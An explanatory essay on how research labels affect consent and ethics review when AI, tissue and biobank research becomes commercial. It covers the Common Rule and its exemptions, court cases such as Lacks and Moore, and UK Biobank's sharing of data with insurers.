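# Consent and oversight when AI research practices become commercial products

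## What the research label permits

In November 2022 the US artificial intelligence company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview", a label companies give to early releases they present as a way to learn from use. In February 2023 it began selling subscriptions to the chatbot, which people had helped to test as research.

Hospitals and biobanks (stored collections of human samples and linked health data) faced the problem of research becoming commercial before AI developers did, when tissue that patients had given went into profitable products. AI developers now collect data, attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming) and test what the models can do, including harmful things (capability experiments), and they often justify this work by calling it research. That description is the research label, whether it comes from a law, a contract or only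 a press release. It can bring lighter rules, cheaper access to data and considerable public goodwill. An organisation may later use the system, dataset or result in a product or service that it offers or profits from (commercial deployment), without anyone going back to the people who took part. What did those people agree to, who reviewed the change, and what consent and oversight should apply afterwards?

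Under the US rules for research on people, calling work "research" adds duties, which an AI developer might not expect. A hospital usually needs ethics committee review to run a study on its patients, but not to reorganise its wards. Some newer laws do the reverse. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts certain research systems entirely. An organisation can therefore have good reason to describe the same work as research to one regulator and as product development to another.

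### The line between research and practice

Congress created a national commission in 1974 to set principles for research on human beings and to distinguish research from ordinary medicine. The commission did both in the Belmont Report of April 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report defines practice as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and permit conclusions, and so to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

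Whether an activity counts as research depends on what it is designed to do. Novelty alone doesn't make it research, so a surgeon who improvises is still practising medicine, though the commissioners wanted radically new procedures to move into formal research early. An activity that includes any research must be reviewed, even if it is also treatment. The extra protection makes sense because research subjects take on risk for the sake of other people. The commissioners thought that such volunteers might want to know considerably more about the risks than patients who need care.

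Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model", in which no activity is conceptually both research and practice. Commercial product development fits neither category well. Training a model in order to sell it benefits no particular patient, and the seller may have no interest in producing knowledge that anyone else can use. The commissioners were thinking about biomedical and behavioural studies, and in a footnote they declined to make policy on social experimentation. They did consider products in one respect, writing that when publicly funded research leads to therapeutic devices, justice demands that the advantages not go only to those who can afford them.

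### What the Common Rule covers

Federal agencies turned these principles into the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), the regulation that protects people who take part in federally supported research. They first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. It relies mainly on ethics review boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US, which approve research before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone from outside the institution.

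Under the current definition in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research is a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An activity that meets this definition counts as research whatever its organisers call it. Likewise, a company doesn't bring a product launch under the Common Rule by calling it "research".

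A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them or samples from them through intervention or interaction, and then uses the information or samples. A person is also a human subject if an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them, even if the two never meet. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or can readily find out.

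A project can avoid full review through an exclusion or an exemption. An exclusion limits a law's scope, so the law never applies to the activity. An exemption frees an activity from some or all duties of a law that would otherwise apply, often on conditions. In 2015 the agencies proposed a formal class of "exclusions", eleven kinds of activity that would need no review. Commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how anyone would document it (Walch-Patterson, 2020, *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*). The agencies dropped the class in the final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). They moved some of its contents, such as journalism and public health surveillance, to a list of activities that do not count as research. Others became exemptions. Even without a formal class of exclusions,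 the rule's scope is limited, and a great deal of AI work falls outside it.

### How an AI project avoids full review

Suppose a team wants to train a model on hospital records to predict which patients will need intensive care, and hopes to sell the model later. The team avoids full review if the answer to any one of several questions is favourable.

The rule applies only if the federal government conducts or supports the work, or otherwise brings it under the rule. Projects that a company runs with its own money and data are therefore usually excluded. The 2017 revision left even clinical trials without federal funding outside the rule, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies of the products it regulates. Elisa Hurley, then head of PRIM&R, an organisation for research ethics professionals, puts commercial ownership first among the reasons why AI research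 escapes oversight in PRIMR's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*.

A developer can argue that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research because it produces no generalizable knowledge. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS on these rules, accepted that argument only where the algorithm will never be used beyond its original dataset. It considered a tool for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, to be like a new diagnostic test and said it should get the same degree of regulatory oversight. That seems right, and it would cover the intensive care model, but the committee's advice is not binding.

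If the hospital removes names and other direct identifiers before the team sees the records, the project usually has no human subjects under the Common Rule, so the rule again doesn't apply. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that even a genome sequence counts as not readily identifiable once the name and address are gone. Some developers go further and argue that a photograph they use to teach a system about faces in general isn't "about" the person in it. SACHRP rejected that reading, saying the drafters never intended it.

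Does an exemption apply? Here the project is inside the rule, and the provision that matters most is 46.104(d)(4), for secondary research, meaning research on information or samples that someone first collected for another purpose. It requires no consent if any one of these conditions holds:

- the identifiable information or samples are publicly available;
- the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and will not re-identify them;
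- the work only collects and analyses health information whose use HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already regulates for certain purposes, including research;
- a federal agency does the work, or has it done, with information the government collected for non-research reasons, under specified privacy laws.

So the team could read fully identified records and still qualify, as long as it writes down no identifiers. If someone posting on social media could not expect privacy, the post isn't private information and there may be no human subject. If the post is private information that has nonetheless become publicly available, the exemption covers it. Unlike some other exemptions, this one does not require a limited IRB review of privacy safeguards. Under the HIPAA route, however, a hospital still generally needs the patient's authorisation to use health information for research unless an IRB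 or a privacy board waives it.

A project that fails all these tests may still get light treatment. SACHRP expected such work to count as minimal risk and to qualify for expedited review, in which a single experienced reviewer can approve a study but cannot reject it. It also thought boards would very likely waive consent. A board may do so if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver (and, where it uses identifiable data, without identifiers), and the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. However, if someone has been asked for broad consent to future research and has refused, no board can waive consent for using that person's identifiable material. A data holder that wants to keep a waiver available therefore has a reason not to ask for broad consent.

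Boards apply these rules less neatly than they are written. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees IRBs, summarized one of its workshops in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). At the workshop, Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech discussed four studies of eating in front of the television. The first two are plainly human subjects research: one gives people meals with and without television, and the other has a robot teach some of them about food. In the third, investigators train an algorithm on data that others had already de-identified, and they may think it involves no human subjects. In the fourth, they start with identifiable data and remove the identifiers themselves. Jenkins suspected that boards do not treat the fourth case consistently.

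### Long-range effects and the missing reviewer

When an IRB does review a study in full, it must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same paragraph, 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count among those risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board therefore weighs the social value of the knowledge but not the social harm that using it could cause. The Belmont commissioners had made no such exclusion. They listed society at large, and special groups within it, among those whom the risks of research may affect.

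In a drug trial the volunteers bear much of the risk, so the omission does limited damage. Hurley argues that with AI, the people whose records train a model face a fairly low risk, mainly re-identification, while the serious risk falls on the people to whom somebody later applies it. Her example is an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers widely used to choose patients for more intensive care. Its designers used past health spending as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm ranked them as needing less help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in 2019. An IRB reviewing the training of such a system could have asked about the confidentiality of the records, but on the usual reading of the rule, it could not have considered how hospitals would use the scores.

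That reading is open to challenge. A sale planned for next year is hardly a long-range effect, and the provision's own example is public policy, which is very different from a product launch. But SACHRP expected most boards to read it as excluding group harms from profiling or entrenched bias, and a cautious board has little reason to challenge that reading. The limit also has some merit. IRB members know about consent and study design but have no special skill in forecasting markets, and a board that could stop a study because it disliked the likely uses of the findings would have worrying power over science. At the OHRP workshop, Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, warned against "mission creep" for overburdened boards. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs an IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, thought boards must have a role in AI but could not do the job alone.

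No one else is required to review what the board leaves out. The board's authority covers the research, and once the model is trained and on sale, there may be no study left to suspend. If the model is a medical device, the FDA may examine it, but to judge whether it is safe and effective. The Common Rule does not require anyone to ask whether the people whose data trained the model would have agreed to the sale.

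### SACHRP's conclusions on AI

In October 2022, SACHRP approved an overall judgment that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. The committee thought researchers were making lawful use of exemptions that regulators had written before large-scale data analysis was common. Patients have to hand over information to get treatment, so they never really choose whether to contribute. People post on social media without knowing how else their posts will be used. A promise of anonymity also weakens each time someone combines datasets.

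The committee also warned that better anonymisation would not stop models from inferring private facts that people never disclosed. Researchers may be able to use these inferences to build "virtual subjects" and study them free of the rules, even though this would not differ meaningfully from studying identifiable people. SACHRP asked the HHS secretary to consider whether identifiability is still a useful boundary, to draw a more careful line between public and private information, and to weigh harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. It argues mostly from the text of the rule and does not count how many projects escape oversight. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind offered some support at the OHRP workshop, where he said that IRBs review surprisingly few of the AI projects that involve human participants.

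There is little sign that the federal government is moving in the committee's direction. HHS terminated SACHRP effective March 31, 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimated that cuts that spring left OHRP with about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed protection for people whose identifiable data are used in AI applications as a question for policymakers to consider. That September, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter piece hostile to the administration, quoted an HHS agenda notice for a proposed rule that would loosen the Common Rule's requirements. HHS had not yet published the proposed rule.

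### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Where consent is necessary, its scope can vary. Specific consent is agreement to one described study. The investigator must explain, among other things, the study's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and expected benefits, and must make clear that the person can refuse or leave without penalty. If the study collects identifiable information or samples, the form must also say whether the team might remove the identifiers and reuse the material in future studies without asking again.

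Broad consent is agreement to a general area of future research. Under the Common Rule, it covers the storage and secondary use of identifiable information and samples, which may continue indefinitely. The form must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow, and must say what kinds of institutions might do them. Unless the holder plans to send people details of each study, the form must also say that they will not be told about particular studies and might have refused some of them. An IRB then does a limited review, which includes checking that each new study falls within what people agreed to.

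Under dynamic consent, the holder continues to tell participants about new uses, usually through a website or an app, and participants can agree, refuse or change earlier choices the same way. The Common Rule neither requires dynamic consent nor gives it a category of its own.

Surprisingly little of this concerns money. The rule provides, "when appropriate", for a statement that a person's biospecimens may be used for commercial profit and whether the person will share in it. That provision does not mention records, scans or text, the material most AI developers want.

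Requiring more consent has drawbacks, however. Silverman told the OHRP workshop that individual consent would probably be impracticable for the very large datasets that medical AI needs. He added that people who enrol in studies are generally unrepresentative, so a model trained only on willing participants could disadvantage everyone else. He still saw value in asking, as a matter of respect and openness, and wanted at least public notice of how researchers use medical records. The conflict between seeking consent and avoiding bias is sharpest for the groups that a biased model would harm.

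### Four changes that the label can hide

An investigator who wants to alter an approved study must normally report the change to the IRB and wait for approval. That duty concerns changes to the research. It does not plainly reach a decision to sell what the research produced, and the Common Rule has no general counterpart to purpose limitation, the European rule against reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose. "Research became commercial" can also describe quite different events, and a safeguard that suits one may do nothing for another:

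- Data pass to a company. The research body stays as it was but hands over samples, records or a dataset, and the dispute is over whether the original consent covered that recipient and that use.
- The research body becomes a company. The data may never leave the building. Its holder now answers to investors, and people who helped a university project or a charity find that they have helped a business.
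- A test becomes a product. A system that the public tried out as an experiment goes on sale, with their feedback built into it. Often no IRB saw the test in the first place, and the only agreement is a set of terms of service.
- A test affects outsiders. A capability experiment reaches people or computers that were never part of it, so there is no earlier consent to interpret, and the harm can come before anything is on sale.

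## Donated tissue and the American consent rules

For decades, American doctors and universities passed patients' tissue to other laboratories, and eventually to companies. Some of those patients sued. Most of the cases settled, so judges seldom ruled on what the patients had agreed to. But the lawsuits did much to establish who must tell patients when money is involved, and the publicity helped push the federal government to rewrite its consent rules.

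### Henrietta Lacks's cells

In January 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore diagnosed cervical cancer in Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five. During her treatment a surgeon took tissue from her cervix without her knowledge or consent, and some of it went to George Gey, the hospital's head of tissue research. She died that October. Her cells kept dividing in Gey's laboratory, which no human cells had done before, and scientists around the world came to rely on "HeLa" cells for research, including work on the polio vaccine and in vitro fertilisation.

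Two accounts differ on how bad this was by the standards of the day. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* (Beskow, 2016) describes doctors who took samples during diagnosis and treatment and passed portions to a researcher, as was common practice. Lacks's estate alleges that the surgeon cut the tissue purely for research while Lacks was under anaesthetic for something else, and that two senior doctors had planned to collect such samples from women in the segregated wards, according to a judge's summary in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024). The difference matters legally because operating on a patient without consent was already battery in 1951.

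Gey gave the cells away to scientists who asked. Johns Hopkins maintains that it never sold or profited from the cells (Witte, 2026, *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells*), but many companies patented ways of using them. The family received nothing, and some members were chronically ill and had no health insurance.

In 2013 a research team posted the genome of a HeLa strain online. This broke no law, though the data gave some indication of the genetic risks of Lacks's living descendants. After protests the team took the sequence down, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed with the family that researchers with NIH funding should deposit HeLa genomes in a restricted database. Family members sit on the committee that reviews requests to use it, but the agreement gave them no money.

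The estate then sued the companies. It settled with Thermo Fisher, a laboratory supplier, in 2023, and with the drug company Novartis in February 2026. *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) reports a third settlement that March, with Viatris, a generic drugmaker that the estate accused of testing a herpes treatment and an antidepressant on HeLa cells. All three agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies paid for the cells or to end the publicity. The fourth case, against the gene therapy company Ultragenyx, was still going on in March 2026 and has produced a ruling on what a later user of the cells may owe.

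### Moore, the Canavan families and two patents

In 1976, surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) removed John Moore's spleen, a reasonable treatment for his rare leukaemia. For the next seven years he travelled from Seattle for follow-up visits at which his physician, David Golde, took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Moore said he went because Golde had told him the visits were necessary for his health. Meanwhile, Golde turned Moore's cells into a cell line. The university applied for a patent on the cell line in January 1981 and received it in 1984, according to Casebriefs, a study aid for law students. A biotechnology company, Genetics Institute, gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. When the drug company Sandoz joined the agreement in 1982, the payment rose by $110,000.

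In *John Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed that Moore's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and asked which would entitle him to sue. The court let him proceed against Golde for failing to disclose his own interests. Before asking for consent to a procedure, a physician must tell the patient about any research or financial interest that could affect the physician's medical judgment. For example, a doctor who stands to gain from a patient's blood has a reason to order blood tests that the patient doesn't need.

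Moore also sued for conversion, the wrongful treatment of someone else's property as one's own, and lost that claim against every defendant. Because conversion requires no fault, the majority feared that any scientist who handled the cells would be liable for a missing consent they had no way of knowing about, and that research would suffer. It also considered the patented cell line legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body. Justice Allen Broussard, who dissented in part, agreed with the majority about disclosure but thought the property ruling one-sided. He argued that UCLA could have sued for conversion if a rival had stolen the cells from its laboratory, so the ruling treated them as the university's property while denying Moore the same right. The majority's worry is a good reason to protect a laboratory that received a sample years later, but a much weaker reason to protect Golde,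 who knew where the cells came from and what Moore had not been told.

*Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute* (2003) concerned a researcher who did not owe his donors a doctor's duties. Canavan disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder, more common among Ashkenazi Jews. From 1987, Daniel Greenberg and other parents of affected children helped the researcher Reuben Matalon look for the gene by giving him blood and tissue, recruiting other families and raising money. Matalon found the gene in 1993, after moving to Miami Children's Hospital. The hospital patented it in 1997 and began charging laboratories for each test and limiting how many they could do. The families said they had always understood that any test would be affordable and widely available, but nobody had put this in writing.

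A federal judge in Florida dismissed most of their claims. He declined to extend Moore's duty of disclosure to researchers who were not treating the donors, because he thought this would be unworkable and discourage research. He also agreed that the families had no property rights in samples they had given away. He did allow a claim for unjust enrichment, which alleged that the hospital had gained something it would be unfair to keep without paying. The families had contributed time and money as well as blood to a joint effort. The parties settled later that year, and the hospital kept its right to charge for clinical tests.

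### The Havasupai samples and the Texas blood spots

Members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of diabetes, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the early 1990s for what they believed was diabetes research. The consent form many of them signed referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples to the Americas, though the tribe has its own account of its origins. A tribe member found out by chance at a university presentation in 2003. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the remaining blood and apologised. No court decided whether the form had covered the later studies.

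No one sold a product in the Havasupai case, but it shows that broad consent wording may not prevent disputes. Although the researchers had signed consent forms, the donors could still object on the basis of what people had told them when they signed. Companies that rely on broad consent for commercial work could face the same complaint.

Texas hospitals prick the heels of newborn babies to screen them for serious diseases, and from 2002 the state health department kept the leftover blood spots for research without asking parents. Five parents sued in 2009, and the state settled and agreed to destroy about five million samples. Journalists then discovered that the state had given about 800 spots to a US military laboratory that was building a DNA database. Other parents alleged that the state had traded blood spots with private companies, but a federal judge dismissed their case for lack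 of standing, so the allegation never reached a trial.

Much of the useful research that those spots might have supported was lost with them. Congress responded in 2014 by requiring parental consent for federally funded research on newborn blood spots, but only until the government revised the Common Rule. In *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*, Caulfield, Burningham and colleagues (2014) cite the Havasupai and Texas disputes as reminders of how easily public trust can shift.

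### The attempt to require consent

The Department of Health and Human Services announced in 2011 that it was considering revising the Common Rule, and in September 2015 federal agencies published a detailed proposal. Under the proposal, a person would count as a human subject whenever researchers used their biospecimens, whether or not the samples carried a name. Researchers would then need consent for nearly all work on samples, including tissue left over from surgery. People could give broad consent once, and the form would have to mention commercial use and profit. In an article about the plan, its leading proponents cited the dispute over the HeLa genome as evidence that participants deserved more respect.

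The plan set stricter consent rules for biological samples than for information. A hospital would have needed consent to share an unnamed tumour sample but not the unnamed medical record that went with it. Meeder and Doerr (2025), in *Our Theater of Anonymity*, find this combination puzzling, since the same reform reduced oversight of research on identifiable data. Jerry Menikoff, who then directed the Office for Human Research Protections, described the risks of data-heavy studies as "informational" rather than physical. But research on a stored, leftover sample carries no physical risk either. Even if the agencies had adopted the proposal in full, it would not have covered most of the data that AI developers now want.

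Beskow also points out that the proposal would have removed ethics board review from later studies of stored samples without replacing it with another independent check. Yet people who accept broad consent in surveys have generally been told that a committee will oversee the research. A patient could have signed one form on admission to hospital, and their tissue could then have been used without any independent person reviewing the research.

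Most commenters opposed the sample proposal. Researchers and hospitals predicted an enormous burden of paperwork and slower science, and one critic predicted lost lives. Others thought consent would become one more form for patients to sign on arrival. Meeder and Doerr say the proposal failed partly because it would have made existing biobanks unusable. That seems overstated, since the draft would have let researchers keep using older samples once they had removed the identifiers. To add new samples, however, biobanks would have needed a system for recording who had consented.

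The agencies dropped the new definition in the final rule of January 2017, and the temporary protection for newborn blood spots lapsed with it. They kept the required statement about commercial profit, which covers samples even after someone removes the identifiers. A single sentence can satisfy this requirement without naming a buyer, a product or a price. The statement helps only people who see a consent form, and patients usually don't see one when their hospital gives a company leftover tissue without identifiers.

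Regulators also kept broad consent as an option. Few institutions seem to have wanted it, since respecting refusals would mean tracking every one. Meeder and Doerr doubt that agreeing to unspecified uses forever does much for anyone's autonomy. They also point to a less noticed change, which gave patients less control over their records even though reformers had promised them more control over their samples. Before 2017, the main exemption for secondary research covered only material that already existed when the study began. It now covers records and samples that hospitals have yet to collect, and review boards have been moving studies of medical records into it from a category with closer scrutiny.

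A patient in Lacks's position might still never hear about the research. Beskow works through her case under the rules before the revision, and the answer has hardly changed. A surgeon would need her consent to take extra tissue for a study. But researchers could use what was left over from her biopsy without her knowledge, provided they couldn't readily tell whose it was. The Common Rule would have stopped protecting her once she died.

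### What donors think about commercial use

The agencies had justified the proposal partly by saying that people want researchers to ask permission. The evidence on commercial use is mostly about trust, which falls steeply when a company is involved. Caulfield and colleagues report a survey of 1,201 people in the Canadian province of Alberta, in which 45.1% had "a great deal" of trust in biobank research by university-funded scientists, compared with 19.5% for university scientists with industry funding and 6% for companies. Cancer patients in a separate study gave similar answers (40.4%, 16.3% and 3.2%).

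Someone may distrust drug companies and still be glad that they make drugs, so these numbers don't show what donors want a biobank to tell them. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked about this more directly in *Encouraging Participation and Transparency in Biobank Research* (2018). In a nationally representative sample of US adults, 67% thought biobanks should clearly notify people of possible commercialisation, but only 23% were comfortable with it. Because many people will dislike what a clear notice tells them, a biobank that needs both donors and corporate money has an obvious reason to keep its wording vague.

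Caulfield and colleagues think vague wording may not be enough, noting an argument that a generic reference to commercial research could be legally insufficient. They say a public biobank whose forms never mentioned companies may have to ask its donors for consent again before partnering with one. They also suggest that sharing some of the benefits with the community might make commercial involvement more acceptable.

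Surveys about consent in general are less favourable to the reformers than the agencies implied. However, asking people which arrangement they prefer can make their disagreement look larger than it is. In one survey that the government cited, 4,659 US adults considered a hypothetical biobank run by the NIH and other federal health agencies. Beskow reports that 48% preferred to give permission once and 42% wanted researchers to ask about each project. When some of the same investigators later randomly assigned people to one arrangement or the other, 76% of 1,528 people were willing to join under broad consent and 74% of 1,533 under study-specific consent. In a telephone survey of 751 people in Iowa, only 18% chose an opt-out system as their favourite, but 78% supported it.

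Beskow concludes that policymakers should ask what people find acceptable as well as what they prefer. That seems right, but the respondents were thinking about biobanks run by the government or a local university. Given how trust fell in Alberta, it would be a mistake to assume that three-quarters of them would also have accepted a biobank run by a company.

### The case for using unnamed samples without asking

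The case for consent is weaker for most samples than the lawsuits suggest. Beskow stresses how unusual Lacks was. One person's tissue is rarely valuable, and discoveries usually depend on samples from hundreds or hundreds of thousands of people. Leftover tissue would otherwise be thrown away, and studying it puts no one in physical danger. Contacting every donor costs money that could pay for research.

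Consent also benefits people less than its defenders hope. Many participants don't understand the long forms they sign. Across four systematic reviews of attempts to improve understanding, only one-to-one conversations with someone who knew the study consistently helped. Few hospitals could provide these for every patient whose biopsy might one day be useful.

A cheaper alternative is to tell people clearly and let them refuse. At a Dutch cancer institute, staff gave some patients a short spoken explanation and a leaflet with an opt-out form. Others got only the hospital's general leaflet, which mentioned research in passing, and 73% of them later said they had not seen the passage or couldn't remember it. Among all the patients who answered the follow-up questionnaire, 43% preferred the opt-out with a proper explanation, more than chose any other system. The study included only 264 patients,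 but it suggests that hospitals could respect most people's wishes without asking everyone for a signature. It also suggests that a line in an admission form is poor notice, because many patients would miss or forget it.

The exemption's assumption that removing the name protects the donor is harder to defend. In 2013 Yaniv Erlich and his colleagues identified nearly 50 people from supposedly anonymous genomes. In many families the Y chromosome and the surname both pass from father to son, so the researchers could infer surnames by searching public genealogy websites for matching Y-chromosome markers. They then narrowed the candidates with details such as age and state. Meeder and Doerr argue that investigators can now do something similar with health records and data from wearable devices, since the combination may be unique to one person, and that machine learning could expose people unintentionally.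 They call the present system a "theater of anonymity". Technical defences, such as adding statistical noise or sending the model to the data instead of releasing the data, each limit the science in some way.

How much this weakens the exemption depends on who might try to identify donors. Beskow agrees that no one can make genomic data truly anonymous, but says that identifying an ordinary donor would take intent, skill and a reason to try. Meeder and Doerr don't count the donors who have been harmed this way. A contract that forbids re-identification, together with controlled access, probably deals with much of the risk from honest researchers. These measures do little to stop a thief, or a company that already holds a lot of other information on the same people. In the 2017 rule, the agencies committed to re-examining the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, acknowledging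 that it would change.

AI inference is a harder problem because, as SACHRP warned, anonymisation does not prevent it. Removing the names from the Havasupai samples would not have protected the tribe either, since a finding about inbreeding or schizophrenia would reflect on every member. Meeder and Doerr want researchers to consult communities a study is likely to affect and to rely less on individual signatures. They note that some communities, especially people with rare diseases, would gladly give up privacy for faster research. Their approach suits groups with a representative body, such as a tribal council or a patients' association, but it is much less clear who could speak for everyone who had a chest scan in Ohio last year.

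The usual defence of the exemption also has a more basic problem, because it treats privacy as the only thing a donor could care about. Perfect anonymity would not have addressed Moore's main complaint, which was that his doctor had a hidden stake in his body. It also would not have satisfied the Canavan families, who objected to the price and scarcity of a test they had helped to create, or the Havasupai, who objected to the purpose of the research.

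### What doctors, researchers and later users owe

After *Moore*, a treating physician in California has a clear duty to disclose research and financial interests before taking tissue, and that duty comes from the physician's relationship with the patient. The Supreme Court of California didn't impose it directly on Golde's fellow researcher, the university or the companies, though it left Moore free to amend his complaint against them. In *Greenberg* the judge refused to impose it on a researcher who had worked with the families for years. An AI company that trains on hospital scans has a more distant relationship with the patient than any of these, so on this reasoning it would have no duty to tell the patient anything.

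In the Ultragenyx case, the Lacks estate took a different route and sought restitution. According to the estate, the company uses a HeLa system to manufacture material for gene therapies and has licensed its technology in a $200 million deal. Ultragenyx replied that the family had sued the wrong defendant decades too late, since Johns Hopkins scientists had given the cells away. Law360's *Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells* (2024) reports that the company also said it had never sold a consumer product made from the cells.

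Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss the suit in May 2024. Under Maryland law, the estate has to show that Lacks conferred a benefit on the company, that the company knew it had the benefit, and that keeping it without payment would be unfair. Boardman held that the benefit is the cells themselves and that the profits are not a separate benefit, though they may help show what the cells are worth. She left open whether Lacks still owned her tissue after surgeons removed it, because the claim doesn't depend on ownership. The estate can therefore avoid the obstacle that defeated Moore's conversion claim.

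Ultragenyx doesn't need to have done anything wrong itself for the claim to succeed. Boardman compared its position to that of a dealer who unknowingly buys a stolen car for less than it is worth and still has to answer to the owner. A buyer who pays fair value in good faith, with no notice of the earlier claim, generally has a defence. Ultragenyx will find that difficult to prove because the origin of HeLa cells is famous and the company's own website describes it. The company's distance from a surgeon who acted seventy years earlier, in 1951, may reduce what it has to pay, but doesn't defeat the claim under Maryland law. Boardman acknowledged that the company's work may help many patients, but left the balance of fairness for later and decided only that the estate may try to prove its case.

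The reasoning could extend to data. Boardman discussed an example from the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an influential summary of American law, in which a local pharmacy sells its customers' information to a national chain, violating their privacy rights. The customers can recover from the pharmacy or the chain. An AI developer that bought wrongfully obtained medical records might be in the chain's position.

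But each ground on which Boardman found the enrichment plausibly unfair depends on a wrong, such as a battery or a doctor's breach of trust. The Canavan families did not need to show such a wrong because they had given years of work and money as well as blood. A patient whose hospital lawfully removes her name and sells her scans to an AI company can make neither argument.

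## UK Biobank, insurers and embryo screening

UK Biobank is a British charity that keeps samples, genetic data and health records from half a million volunteers for approved researchers around the world. Unlike Henrietta Lacks, who never knew that researchers had her cells, the volunteers signed a form and could read beforehand that companies might use their data. They gave broad consent to health research, and the disputes since then have been about how much commercial activity that consent covers.

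### What the volunteers agreed to

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank used National Health Service (NHS) records to invite people aged 40 to 69 to assessment centres. During a visit of two to three hours, volunteers answered questions about their health, work and family history, had their blood pressure, grip strength and other measurements taken, and gave blood and urine samples. They also agreed to let UK Biobank follow their medical records for many years.

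Each UK Biobank volunteer accepted a series of statements on a touch screen. In the *Consent Form* (2006), they gave permission to store and use their records and samples for "health-related research purposes", even after they died or lost mental capacity. They gave up all rights to the samples and accepted that they would not benefit financially if, for example, the research led to a commercial treatment.

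UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) told people that they could not permit some types of research and refuse others. Its only example of commercial users was companies "looking for new treatments". UK Biobank's *Further Information Leaflet* (2009) described them more broadly as "pharmaceutical and other health-based companies", again because they might help to find treatments, and warned that nobody could predict every use over the coming decades. Both leaflets assured people that insurers and employers would not receive "any individual's information, samples or test results".

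### Who approves access

UK Biobank opened the collection to researchers in 2012. Universities and companies apply on the same terms. Applicants must be genuine researchers with a health-related project in the public interest and must publish their results, and their institutions must sign a contract on how they will handle the data. In *Consent and its discontents*, the philosopher Gulzaar Barn (2025) quotes a 2019 article in which people involved with UK Biobank called access "relatively permissive". An access committee within UK Biobank decides on applications. It checks that a project is viable and meets the requirements, and concentrates on contentious proposals and on biological samples. An ethics group at Oxford University advises the committee as a consultant, though it is unclear whether it does so routinely.

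UK Biobank does not need an outside committee's approval for each project. In the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), the regulator's head explains that UK Biobank grants access itself, under a general approval a research ethics committee gave it in April 2021. Volunteers had read in the leaflets that only researchers with "relevant scientific and ethics approval for their planned research" would get access. They could easily have taken that to mean an independent committee would review every study.

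The leaflets also described an independent monitor, the Ethics and Governance Council, funded by two of the project's founding bodies. UK Biobank has since replaced it with an Ethics Advisory Committee that belongs to its own board. In 2024, Metcalf and Sadowski's *Asserting the public interest in health data* still described the council as in place, which suggests that the change attracted little notice.

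Barn cites a critic who considered the old council "toothless" and unable to intervene meaningfully, so replacing it may have changed few decisions. But volunteers had joined on the understanding that someone outside UK Biobank would monitor how it used the collection.

### The promise about insurers

After UK Biobank was announced in 2002, critics feared that insurers would use its data to discriminate against people, and UK Biobank promised that insurers would not get it. Until February 2006, its website said that insurers would see no individual results, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data", according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023). UK Biobank says it had revised this by the time main recruitment began in 2007. The later leaflets kept the promise about individuals but dropped the one about anonymised data,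 and neither leaflet mentions the earlier, wider promise.

Between 2020 and 2023, UK Biobank gave several insurance companies access to de-identified data. The *Observer* reported this on 12 November 2023, alleging that UK Biobank had broken its public commitments and had never explicitly told participants that insurers might use their data. Yves Moreau, an expert in genetics and AI, told the newspaper that the data sharing looked like a "serious and disturbing breach of trust", according to BioNews.

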